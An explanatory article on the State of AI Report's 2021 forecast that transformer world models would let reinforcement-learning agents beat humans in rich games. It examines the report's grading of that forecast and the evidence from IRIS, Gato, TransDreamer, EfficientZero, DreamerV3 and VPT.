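# The State of AI Report's 2021 forecast that transformer world models would let game-playing agents beat humans

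## What did the 2021 report predict, and how was it graded?

The State of AI Report is a yearly survey of artificial intelligence, published as a long slide deck. Each edition since 2018 has ended with predictions for the year ahead. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth wrote the edition of 12 October 2021. Benaich runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, and Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, called Hogarth a prominent London angel investor. They made eight predictions for the next twelve months. The first, in *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), was about game-playing programs: "Transformers replace recurrent networks to learn world models with which RL agents surpass human ..."

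The 2021 report predicted that programs that learn games by trial and error would practise inside a simulation learned by a neural network, and would become better than people at big, varied games. The network would be a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, instead of the recurrent network used in earlier systems. Hogarth and Benaich (2022), in *State of AI Report*, graded the forecast "Yes" on 11 October 2022, one day short of a year later.

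### World models, recurrent networks and transformers

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Model-free agents learn only from real play. They can become very strong, but they tend to need far more practice than a person does. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next in an environment, given what has happened so far and an action. It can help an agent learn more from the same amount of real play.

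In a maze game, for example, a player might pick up a key in one room and reach a locked door forty moves later. At first the agent plays badly, and the program stores every picture, action and reward. The world model trains on those records until it can use the forty pictures so far and the action "open" to predict the next picture and whether a reward comes with it. Then the agent practises on the model. It picks an action, the model generates the next picture and reward, and this repeats over thousands of short runs without playing the real game. Researchers call this learning in imagination. Afterwards the agent returns to the real maze and gets further than before, which adds records of rooms that were missing from the model's training data.

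All of this depends on how accurate the model is. If the door in the model opens without the key, the agent will learn to leave the key behind and will then get stuck in the real maze.

A recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory forward one step at a time. To predict the door correctly, it has to retain the fact that the player holds the key through forty updates, each of which can overwrite part of the memory. A transformer instead reads the history as a sequence of tokens (symbols from a finite vocabulary, which here stand for parts of an image), and each token can attend directly to earlier ones. Its prediction at the door can therefore use the moment the player picked up the key, however many moves ago that was, as long as that moment is still in the sequence.

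Transformers need much more computation than recurrent networks as the history gets longer. A recurrent network does the same amount of work at every step, so doubling the history doubles the work. A transformer compares each token with all those before it. If one picture takes ten tokens, forty moves make 400 tokens and roughly 80,000 comparisons, while eighty moves make 800 tokens and roughly 320,000. Hogarth and Benaich pointed to this quadratic growth in 2021, and to one attempt to avoid it, DeepMind's Perceiver, which compares the input with a small learned vector instead of with itself. A year later they found that no such alternative had been widely adopted, and that GPT-3, PaLM and the other large language models all still used the original attention mechanism. The amount of computation is a serious objection to using transformers in an agent that needs thousands of imagined runs.

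The case for transformers in 2021 rested mostly on their results in other fields. They had already displaced recurrent networks in language, and the 2021 edition reported that they had reached the top in computer vision, as the 2020 edition had predicted. The 2021 deck had thinner evidence on long memory. It described Google experiments in which a convolutional network (a design that builds up its representation of the input from small neighbourhoods) beat a leading transformer on seven of eight language tasks, though transformers were still better at linking distant parts of a sequence. These experiments did not compare transformers with recurrent networks, which was the comparison relevant to the forecast.

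### What agents could already do in October 2021

Much of what the forecast describes had already happened piecemeal. DeepMind's MuZero, which appeared in *Nature* in December 2020, learned its own model of each game's dynamics, whereas its predecessors had been given the rules. It matched the earlier AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and, as Hogarth and Benaich reported, outscored the best model-free systems on Atari, a benchmark of simple console games. MuZero's model predicts only what matters for the agent's decisions, and the agent uses it to search ahead before each move.

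DreamerV2 came closer to the scheme in the forecast. It learned its behaviour purely inside a world model learned from pixels, and it passed human level on the 55-game Atari benchmark with a single graphics processor. Its world model used a recurrent network, so the steps that remained in October 2021 were replacing that network with a transformer and beating people at a harder game.

The 2021 deck's example of a rich environment was XLand, a 3D simulation in which DeepMind trained agents on 3.4 million tasks across 700,000 games. The agents could then cope with hand-designed games they had never seen, and they showed general behaviours such as experimenting and cooperating. Hogarth and Benaich presented this as a result about generalisation and did not compare the agents with human players.

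Beating strong humans at a complex game wasn't new either. DeepMind's AlphaStar had defeated one of the world's strongest StarCraft II players 5–0, and the State of AI Report had already counted that result as a hit for one of its 2018 predictions. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. Both games hide part of the map from each side and involve thousands of decisions per match, which makes them much more complex than any Atari game. But neither system used a learned world model. Both relied on enormous amounts of play in the actual game, with AlphaStar starting from records of human matches.

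What was new in the forecast, then, was the combination. It requires four things together:

1. a transformer world model in place of a recurrent one;
2. an agent that learns by RL in that model;
3. play that is better than human;
4. a large, rich game.

Each of the last three had a precedent in 2021. No well-known system had all four.

The prediction's wording is ambiguous. "Replace" could mean that one transformer world model does the job of a recurrent one, or that researchers in general abandon recurrent ones; the list above uses the easier reading. Hogarth and Benaich named no game and no human reference score, and they didn't define "large and rich". On its page about its own accuracy, the State of AI Report describes its predictions as checkable, with "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". This prediction has a deadline, but whether it has a threshold depends on how one interprets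 "human performance".

Even that can be hard to measure reliably, as the 2021 deck itself shows. Hogarth and Benaich covered a re-examination of six leading algorithms on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent about two hours of play per game. Researchers had been running each algorithm only a handful of times and reporting a single figure, such as the median. The re-examination found that such figures can be far above or below the true value. Whether an agent is judged to have passed human level on such a benchmark can therefore depend on which average is used and how many runs it covers.

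### The grade

Hogarth and Benaich graded four of the eight 2021 predictions "Yes" and four "No" on their 2022 scorecard. On the forecast about world models, they wrote that DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer that learned hundreds of tasks by imitation, "makes progress in this direction" but "is not trained with RL". They also wrote that IRIS, an agent from the University of Geneva that learns inside a transformer world model, "solves tasks in Atari environments". They did not say in either remark that the forecast had come true.

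The verdict is softer later in the same deck. The slide about Gato includes the claim that it "partially proves our 2021 Prediction", without naming the prediction. This is almost certainly the world-model forecast, the only one under which the scorecard cites Gato. The slide is the last in a run of three that begins with a different 2021 forecast, about small networks for image recognition, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model for robotics, games and text is no evidence on that. The remaining six forecasts concerned ASML's share price, Anthropic's publications, chip company mergers, DeepMind's work in the physical sciences, the JAX programming framework and a new AI start-up. The next slide restates the world-model forecast in full and cites IRIS as the evidence, with scores above human level on 10 of 26 Atari games.

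So one edition contains both "Yes" and "partially proves" for what is almost certainly the same prediction. An in-between grade, "Sort of", was available. The 2021 scorecard had used it for a prediction about a corporate lab closing, and the 2022 edition used it again on the slide right after the scorecard.

On a 2026 page, the State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that "was directionally right but failed a specific condition", such as a threshold that events approached but didn't cross. A partial earns half credit in one of the report's two published accuracy figures and none in the other. Hogarth and Benaich may not have had exactly this rule in mind in 2022. The published totals show no partials for the 2021 predictions, though.

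The grading that year may have been lenient in general. Another of the four "Yes" grades went to the image-recognition forecast, which had predicted that small hybrid networks would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with ten times fewer parameters. The evidence was a Google model that reached 89.53% with 475 million parameters against 2.44 billion, about five times fewer. The model missed both targets, so the forecast looks like a clear partial by the later definition.

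Through its 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a score of 57% with half credit for partials. Changing the world-model forecast from a hit to a partial would leave that score at 57% after rounding, but would lower the score for the 2021 forecasts from 50% to 44%.

### What happened to the verdict afterwards

The forecast was still listed as a "Hit" in mid-November 2026 on the report's public scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, but the justification has changed. It now reads, in full, that Gato and IRIS "make progress in this direction". In 2022 that phrase applied only to Gato and came with an admission that Gato had not learned by RL. The new version omits that admission and the fact that IRIS played Atari. The scorecard's downloadable data still link to the original slides, which include the admission.

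This matters a little because the State of AI Report grades its own predictions and admits that doing so takes judgement. As a safeguard, it promises to give the evidence for every verdict, so that readers who find one generous can disagree. Its accuracy page also promises that "verdicts are never quietly revised", which holds here in the sense that a "Yes" from 2022 is still counted as a hit.

On a bonus slide in the 2022 edition, Hogarth and Benaich revisited six predictions from 2018 to 2020 in light of later events. They raised four former misses to "Yes", including the 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war, and a fifth to "Sort of". They had already marked the sixth, that NVIDIA would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, as correct. No grade went down. The online scorecard doesn't include these upgrades and still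 lists all five as misses. This is stricter, because a one-year forecast that comes true in year four was wrong about the year. By that standard, nothing after October 2022 can make the world-model forecast a success, however well transformer world models have done since.

Later editions have not regraded the forecast, as each scorecard covers only the previous year's predictions. In 2023, the report's producers reviewed all 934 slides of the first five editions to assess the old predictions, according to Data Phoenix's *The State of the State of AI Report compiles half a decade*, and the world-model forecast still counts as a hit. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a summary of its strongest predictions, mentions transformers in vision and the collapse of the Arm deal but not the world-model forecast. In *State of AI Report 2026*, the launch essay for that year's edition, Benaich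 (2026) wrote at some length about world models for cars and robots and gave a few examples of past successes, but did not mention the forecast either.

The 2022 scorecard described Gato as a transformer that predicts "the next state and action", which would make it a world model of a sort. Benaich (2023) contradicted this, apparently by accident, in a later *State of AI Report* slide about RoboCat, a robotics system built on Gato. According to the slide, Gato "only predicted actions", and RoboCat added the prediction of future images. If so, Gato lacked the world model as well as the RL.

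The State of AI Report made two more similar forecasts, and both failed. The first prediction in the 2022 edition was that DeepMind would train a multimodal RL model with 10 billion parameters, an order of magnitude larger than Gato, which had not been trained with RL. A year later, Benaich marked the prediction "NO" because nobody had publicly disclosed such research. RoboCat, the most similar model in that year's report, learned by copying demonstrations.

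The 2023 edition predicted that self-improving AI agents would "crush SOTA" (beat the state of the art by a wide margin) in a complex environment, giving a big-budget video game as its first example. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) graded this prediction "NO" too, although progress in the right direction had been enough for a "Yes" in 2022. It explained: "Not yet, despite promising work on open-endedness, including strong game performance."

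## What did the IRIS agent achieve, and did it justify the grade?

The "Yes" grade depends almost entirely on IRIS, the only system on the 2022 scorecard that combined a transformer world model with reinforcement learning. *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) presented it in September 2022, about a month before the forecast's deadline. The name stands for "Imagination with auto-Regression over an Inner Speech". The inner speech is a small vocabulary of image tokens that the agent uses to represent the game.

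### How IRIS learns

Like other agents that learn in imagination, IRIS repeats a cycle in which it plays the real game, trains its world model on the recorded play, and then trains its policy (the network that chooses actions) only inside that model.

IRIS turns each frame into tokens with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A frame has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The encoder reduces these to 16 vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned table of 512. This gives 16 tokens, which a decoder can turn back into a picture. If every pixel were a token, the computation, which grows with the square of the number of tokens, would rule out a transformer.

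The transformer predicts the next frame's tokens much as GPT predicts the next words of a text. Write *z* for frame tokens and *a* for actions. The transformer draws the *k*-th token of the next frame according to

$$\hat z^{k}_{t+1} \sim p_G\left(\hat z^{k}_{t+1} \mid z_{\le t},\; a_{\le t},\; \hat z^{<k}_{t+1}\right)$$

Each token therefore depends on up to 20 steps of earlier frames and actions, and on the tokens already generated for the new frame. The transformer also predicts the reward and whether the game has ended.

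In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The program picks a real frame from its records, and the encoder turns it into 16 tokens. The policy receives the decoded picture and moves the paddle left, and that action becomes the 17th token. From these 17 tokens, the transformer predicts the reward, which should be positive if the ball breaks a brick, and whether the game ends, which it should if the paddle misses. It also gives a probability to each of the 512 possible values of the next frame's first token. The program draws one value, appends it to the sequence and repeats this for the other 15 tokens. The decoder then produces the new picture, and the policy chooses its next move.

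A run lasts at most 20 such steps, or 340 tokens. A value network estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Without this estimate, the policy would not be trained to account for anything more than 20 moves away. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value network estimated. The paper's settings imply roughly 7 million imagined runs per game, with up to 140 million imagined moves, compared with 100,000 real moves.

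Earlier researchers had found it difficult to train transformers directly on rewards. The transformer in IRIS learns only to predict recorded games, and Micheli and colleagues think this is probably why it needed none of the usual modifications. The policy still contains a recurrent network, but the forecast was about the world model.

IRIS still needed a lot of computation, averaging three and a half days per game on high-end graphics processors, while SPR, the best previous agent that doesn't search ahead, took 4.6 hours on an older one. IRIS also encoded each frame in only 16 tokens, which is not many for a busy picture, and in the game Alien the autoencoder often erased the player. With 64 tokens per frame it drew the player correctly, but the sequences were about four times as long. The score rose only from 420 to 570, against 7,128 for the human reference, so Alien seems hard to learn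 even with a better model.

### Scores on Atari 100k

Micheli and colleagues tested IRIS on the 26 games of Atari 100k, with five training runs per game. The usual measure is the human-normalised score, which rescales the agent's score linearly so that random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1.

After the equivalent of two hours of play, IRIS had a mean of 1.046, slightly above the human reference and well above SPR's 0.616. But its median was only 0.289, and Micheli and colleagues counted it as better than human in 10 of the 26 games. The table shows how much the results varied between games, and its last column comes from a longer experiment with 10 million actions per game.

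| Game | Random play | Human reference | IRIS, 100,000 actions | Human-normalised score | IRIS, 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 70.1 | 5.83 | 98.0 |
| Krull | 1,598.0 | 2,665.5 | 6,616.4 | 4.70 | 7,344.0 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 1.00 | 21.0 |
| Battle Zone | 2,360.0 | 37,187.5 | 13,074.0 | 0.31 | 34,562.5 |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 259.1 | 0.05 | 290.3 |
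| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 420.0 | 0.03 | 1,003.1 |

In Boxing, the human reference scored only 12 points more than random play and IRIS scored 70 more, so its normalised score is 70 ÷ 12, or about 5.8. In Alien, IRIS scored 192 points more than random play and the human reference scored 6,900 more, so its normalised score is about 0.03. An agent with IRIS's Boxing score and no progress in five other games would therefore average close to human level across the six. IRIS's mean normalised score over the 24 games other than Boxing and Krull is about 0.69.

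The count of ten is also a little generous. It includes Pong, where IRIS and the human reference have the same score to one decimal place, and Demon Attack and Freeway, where the margin is about 5% or less. In ten other games, IRIS covered less than an eighth of the gap between random play and the human reference.

The re-examination of Atari 100k that Hogarth and Benaich covered in their 2021 edition proposed correcting this kind of distortion with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. By that measure IRIS scored 0.501, about halfway between random and human play but still clearly better than SPR's 0.337.

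Another agent had already done better on the same benchmark without a transformer. In November 2021, a few weeks after the forecast, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) presented EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero. Its mean score was 1.943 and its median was 1.090, and it passed the human reference in 14 of the 26 games. Like MuZero, it searches ahead in its learned model before each move. It also uses a recurrent network to add up predicted rewards.

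Micheli and colleagues compared IRIS mainly with agents that don't search, since search takes extra computation and makes the program more complicated. That is a fair way to judge a new kind of world model, but it gives the forecast less support, because the first agent to beat the human average on two hours of Atari did so without a transformer world model.

### Why new levels were a problem

IRIS did best in games like Pong, Breakout and Boxing, which stay much the same from start to finish. It did badly in games where something new appears only after an unlikely event. To leave the first level of Frostbite, for example, the player has to build an igloo and then get back to it from the bottom of the screen. An agent that is still learning hardly ever does this by chance, so its recorded play contains almost nothing of the second level. The world model then can't generate that level, and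 the policy can't practise it.

Micheli and colleagues call this a "double exploration problem". The agent has to reach the new level by chance in the real game often enough for the model to learn it, and then the policy has to reach it again in the model's simulation. Krull has more varied levels than Frostbite, but the player moves between them often, so the records cover all of them. IRIS scored higher on Krull than any other agent in the comparison, including EfficientZero.

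The other agents' Frostbite scores fit this explanation. CURL, DrQ and SPR, which train their policies on real play, scored between 1,014 and 1,227 in the same two hours, four to five times IRIS's score. EfficientZero scored 296. These agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

With 10 million actions, a hundred times as many, IRIS improved greatly in most games. Its score in Gopher rose from 2,236 to 97,371, and overall it passed the human reference in 15 games, with a median of 1.207. But it only went from 259 to 290 in Frostbite and stayed at exactly 100 in Private Eye, where the human reference is 69,571. So with about 200 hours of play in each game, IRIS could become better than humans at most of them, but it stayed stuck in some where progress depends on a rare discovery.

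This matters for the forecast because large games are full of such discoveries. A player finds a tool that gives access to a new material, then uses that material to build the next tool. Each step can hold up an agent as the igloo does, and the agent can't reach the later steps until it has learned the earlier ones. An average over Atari games that mostly lack this structure is a poor guide to play in games that have it. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, describe one such benchmark, the 2D survival game Craftax-classic, as requiring deep exploration and long-term reasoning.

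### Gato and TransDreamer

Gato was the other system on the 2022 scorecard. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022) trained it on 604 tasks, using recordings of specialist RL agents along with text and images. It reached the average human score or better in 23 Atari games, and more than twice that score in 11. But it learned to play by copying the specialists, which still outscored it.

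Gato wasn't a world model either, though the scorecard described it as one. It was trained to predict only text and actions. Reed and colleagues write that it does not predict image tokens or other non-text observations, but they mention predicting them as possible future work. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) did turn Gato's architecture into a model of how environments behave, but after the deadline.

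Some of Gato's tasks took place in 3D environments richer than Atari. Reed and colleagues compared its performance on these tasks with that of the specialist agents and not with that of people, so the results don't support the forecast.

TransDreamer, which isn't in the scorecard, is better evidence for the word "replace". In *TransDreamer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the recurrent network in DreamerV2's world model with a transformer. DreamerV2 computes its memory at each step from the previous memory, state and action, while TransDreamer computes it from all the previous states and actions at once. DreamerV2 also uses its memory to interpret each new picture, so it has to process a recording one step at a time. Chen and colleagues made that interpretation depend on the picture alone so that the transformer could train on all the steps in parallel.

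The TransDreamer paper then introduces a game that requires memory. The agent must collect coloured balls in a hidden order, and after a mistake all the balls return to their places, so it helps to remember what has already failed. With four balls, TransDreamer completed the order at least once in 23% of attempts, and DreamerV2 in 7%. On a few simple Atari and simulated control tasks, where the last few frames are enough to play well, the two agents ended up about equal, but TransDreamer usually learned more slowly.

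This supports the argument that transformers help when an agent must use distant memories, but it also shows that switching to a transformer brings little benefit elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not compare TransDreamer with people, and they left Crafter, a small survival game, for future work. Three years later, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) tried the same replacement on Dreamer's next version.

### Did the forecast deserve a "Yes"?

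None of the four systems met all four conditions.

| System | Transformer world model | RL using the world model | Better than human | Large, rich game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Yes | Yes | By the mean; in 10 of 26 games | No, Atari |
| TransDreamer | Yes | Yes | No comparison | No |
| EfficientZero | No, another design | Yes, with search | By mean and median; in 14 of 26 games | No, Atari |
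| Gato | No, predicts text and actions | No | In 23 Atari games | Some 3D tasks, no human comparison |

There is a reasonable case for "Yes". The risky technical part of the forecast was the claim that transformers would work as world models at all, and it came true quickly. Chen and colleagues presented TransDreamer as the first agent of its kind in February 2022, and seven months later IRIS's mean score was above human level on a benchmark that allows very little practice. The forecast set no threshold for "human performance", and the mean human-normalised score is a standard way to measure it. Hogarth and Benaich also described Atari as "a suite of visually complex games" in their 2021 edition, so they may have considered it rich.

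It is hard to accept that Atari counts as large and rich. If it does, DreamerV2 had already surpassed humans in such an environment when Hogarth and Benaich made the prediction, and fulfilling it required changing only one component. A reader in 2021 would surely have expected something more like StarCraft or XLand.

Researchers were also working on richer games. In their 2022 edition, Hogarth and Benaich described VPT, an OpenAI system that had learned to craft diamonds in Minecraft. VPT learned mainly by imitating human play on video, with some RL afterwards. It had no world model, so it couldn't have made the forecast correct, but Minecraft was an example of a large game at the time.

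The better-than-human condition is harder to judge. IRIS meets it by the mean, but not by the median, the interquartile mean or the number of games won. The experiment with 10 million actions would meet it by all four measures, but it isn't mentioned in the 2022 scorecard.

A partial grade seems right. IRIS clearly met the two conditions about method, met the one about human performance only on a favourable average, and failed the one about the game. This fits the State of AI Report's later definition of a partial. A full "Yes" would ignore the forecast's requirement that the game be "large and rich". Someone who cares mainly about the outcome could defend a miss, since no agent of the predicted kind had surpassed people in a large game by October 2022.

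Grading this forecast as a partial would lower the 2021 score from 50% to 44%, and grading it as a miss would lower it to 38%. Over all 69 graded forecasts, the score with half credit for partials would fall from 57.2% to 56.5% or 55.8%, respectively. The strict rate, which counts only full hits, would fall from 47.8% to 46.4% either way. If this forecast and the image-recognition forecast both became partials, the 2021 score would be 38%.

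## What did DreamerV3's Minecraft diamond show?

In January 2023, three months after the forecast's deadline, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. The agent was trained inside a world model and learned, without any recordings of human play, to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a difficult task in a large, rich game. The final version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*.

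### Why a diamond is hard to get

Minecraft is a building and survival game set in a 3D world of one-metre blocks. Each new game generates a new world, so an agent can't memorise a route. Diamonds lie deep underground, and the player has to obtain eleven other items first, in this order: log, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, furnace, iron ingot, iron pickaxe. Mining stone requires at least a wooden pickaxe, iron ore a stone one, and diamond an iron one. The player also needs several of some items, such as three ingots for the iron pickaxe.

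DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode, plus 0.01 for each heart of health it gained and minus 0.01 for each it lost. An episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, so almost every step brought no reward. IRIS had the same problem with rare rewards in Frostbite, but to a much lesser degree.

Researchers had been working on the task for years. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond in the 2019 competition, which set this task. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes the first successes, in a new track that allowed any technique. The winning agent found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts of up to 15 minutes. It learned by RL, but its team had picked 20 useful actions, blocked some of them at certain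 moments and designed a more elaborate reward system. A stricter track banned this kind of help, and its best score was 77, against 646 for the winner of the open track. The three researchers who later built IRIS came third in the strict track with a GPT-2 language model they had trained to imitate expert players.

DreamerV3 was therefore not the first RL agent to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues make the narrower claim that it was the first to do so from scratch, without human data or a curriculum (a schedule of easier tasks). They contrast it with an OpenAI agent described in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). That agent's training concentrated on the items for which its success rate was changing. The 2021 competition winner could count against the claim, because Kanervisto and colleagues mention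 no human recordings in its training. But its team had built a lot of knowledge of Minecraft into it, while DreamerV3 used the same settings as on every other task. Hafner told Scientific American (*This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*) that his team had built the algorithm without Minecraft in mind.

### The recurrent world model

DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model with six parts. In the formulas below, *x* is what the agent observes, *a* is its action, *r* is the reward and *c* records whether the episode continues. In Minecraft, the agent observes a small picture, its inventory and readings such as health. A hat marks a prediction, and ~ means the program draws the value at random from a probability distribution.

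The sequence model is the recurrent network. It computes the memory *h* from the previous memory, the previous code *z* and the last action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The encoder compresses the current observation into a new code, with the memory as context:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The dynamics predictor has to guess that code from the memory alone, without the observation:

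$$\hat z_t \sim p_z(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Learning in imagination depends on this guess, because an imagined game has no real pictures to encode. The reward predictor, the continue predictor and the decoder then use the memory and the code to predict the reward, whether the episode goes on, and the observation itself:

$$\hat r_t \sim p_r(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t), \qquad \hat c_t \sim p_c(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t), \qquad \hat x_t \sim p_x(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t)$$

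Training reduces the errors in these last three predictions and brings the guessed code and the encoder's code closer together. It mostly adjusts the guess, but it also adjusts the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, so that its codes are easier to predict.

DreamerV3 samples the whole code for an imagined frame in one step, while IRIS builds the frame token by token. DreamerV3's policy also works directly from the memory and the code instead of a decoded picture. Imagining frames therefore takes little compute. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 trained on Atari 100k in about a tenth of a day on one graphics processor, a small fraction of what IRIS needed, and scored higher.

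### Learning in runs of less than a second

As in IRIS, a policy and a value network learn inside the model. Hafner and colleagues call them the actor and the critic. Each imagined run starts from a moment in the recorded play and lasts 16 steps. At every step the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor draws the next code and the reward predictor supplies a reward. The program then works backwards through the run to calculate a return for each step:

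$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

Here *v* is the critic's estimate, γ (0.997) makes later rewards count for less, and λ (0.95) controls how much the return relies on imagined rewards instead of the critic's estimates. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns from the gap between each return and the critic's estimate, and gets a small bonus for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring.

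At Minecraft's 20 steps per second, 16 steps are 0.8 seconds of play, and a diamond takes a good player many minutes. The critic has to estimate the value of everything later, but with γ at 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for only about 3% of its full value. The diamond reward therefore gives DreamerV3 almost no incentive while it is chopping its first tree. It more likely learns to get the items one at a time, with the reward for each bringing the next within reach. If so, the eleven intermediate rewards helped a lot, and a single reward for the diamond would have been a much harder test.

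### One set of settings for many tasks

Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes. The main obstacle was scale, since one game may pay 1 point at a time and another thousands. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This turns 1 into 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8, and it also works for negative numbers. For rewards and returns, the networks predict probabilities over a set of widely spaced values, so that a huge target doesn't cause a huge correction.

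DreamerV3 also divides returns by their typical range before training the actor, but only when that range is greater than 1. In Minecraft, an agent can go thousands of steps without a reward, so the range can be tiny. Dividing by it would magnify random errors in the critic's estimates, and the actor would stop exploring too early. When training the world model, DreamerV3 ignores the gap between the guessed and actual codes once it is small enough, so that the model learns more from its other predictions. It also mixes 1% random chance into the code probabilities so that the model never becomes completely certain.

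Hafner and colleagues removed these devices one at a time on 14 tasks and found that all of them helped on average, though each mattered only for some tasks. They also tested the agent's learning signals and found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. This supports the general idea behind the forecast, that an agent benefits from learning how its environment behaves.

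### The Minecraft experiment

In the *Nature* version, Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of DreamerV3 for 100 million steps each. Each run equals about 58 days of play at normal speed and took about nine days on one graphics processor. All ten copies found at least one diamond. Three established model-free algorithms, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, found none, even though the researchers had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for the game. Some of these agents reached the iron pickaxe. The average total reward per episode was 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Completing the chain earns a reward of 12.

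DreamerV3 found a diamond within 100 million steps, but it did not find them regularly. By the end of training, it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, Hafner and colleagues reported in a 2024 revision of the preprint. The rate was still rising when training stopped.

The first version of the preprint reports weaker results from a larger experiment. Only 24 of 40 runs completed the chain, in a total of 50 episodes out of more than 110,000. The earliest diamond came after about 30 million steps, or 17 days of play according to Hafner and colleagues' project page. Scientific American reports that a first diamond took nine days of continuous play, but it seems to have confused playing time with the nine days of computing.

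The researchers also made the game easier in several ways. Breaking a block in Minecraft normally means holding down a button, and gathering one log takes about 60 of these actions in a row. An untrained agent choosing at random among DreamerV3's 25 actions would manage this about once in 10^84 attempts. Hafner and colleagues therefore made blocks break within a few steps, as Kanitscheider and colleagues had done. DreamerV3 could also craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu, and it received its inventory as a list of numbers. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding a button down isn't what makes Minecraft interesting, which seems fair. The agent still had to explore unfamiliar terrain and make a long chain of tools, which was hard enough that the other three algorithms failed.

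### VPT and human players

OpenAI's VPT had collected diamonds seven months earlier, with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and normal block breaking. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, recorded the key presses and mouse movements of paid contractors during about 2,000 hours of play. They used the recordings to train a network that works out which keys a player is pressing from the video before and after each moment. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and a second network learned to imitate the players in them.

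Imitation alone produced an agent that could chop trees and occasionally build a crafting table. Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of the early game, and then with RL over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. With the same RL but no videos, the agent never even learned to gather logs reliably. VPT had no world model, so all of this RL took place in the real game, over roughly 14 billion frames. DreamerV3 used 100 million frames, though in an easier version of the game.

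Baker and colleagues also gave human players the same goal and the same ten minutes, which makes theirs the most useful human comparison.

| Player | Learned from | Controls | Time limit | Attempts with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players in the VPT study | Experience of the game | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | 15% |
| VPT | Human video, then RL | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
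| 2021 competition winner | RL with hand-designed rewards | 20 chosen actions | 15 minutes | 21% |
| DreamerV3 | RL in a recurrent world model | 25 actions, fast block breaking | 30 minutes | 0.4% |

VPT was slightly better than these players at finding diamonds and clearly better at making iron pickaxes, with a success rate of over 80% against 57%. It was much worse at the final goal, making a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts against 12% for the human players. (The first DreamerV3 preprint gives 2.5% as VPT's rate for diamonds, which is a mistake.)

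Hafner and colleagues write that experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, citing the VPT paper. But that paper gives a time of more than 20 minutes for the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, so a single diamond probably takes less. DreamerV3 is far behind human experts, who can typically find a diamond in every world, according to the first preprint. DreamerV3 failed in about 249 of every 250 episodes, even with the faster block breaking and a 30-minute limit.

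### What the diamond means for the forecast

DreamerV3 combined the two features that were hardest to find together in 2022, reinforcement learning inside a world model and a game that is clearly large and rich. But it can't justify the "Yes" grade, because its world model is recurrent rather than a transformer, it appeared after the deadline, and it played much worse than people.

If anything, DreamerV3's result counts against the forecast that transformers would replace recurrent networks in world models. The forecast implied that recurrent networks were limiting world models and that transformers would let agents handle richer games. An agent with a better-engineered recurrent model collected diamonds in Minecraft only four months after IRIS appeared with its Atari results. The experiment shows that an agent could do this without a transformer world model in early 2023, but not that a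 transformer would have done worse, because Hafner and colleagues didn't test one in Minecraft.

In June 2022, well before the deadline, VPT reached about human level on part of a demanding task in a rich game. Hogarth and Benaich were roughly right about how soon agents would reach that level, but not about the method.

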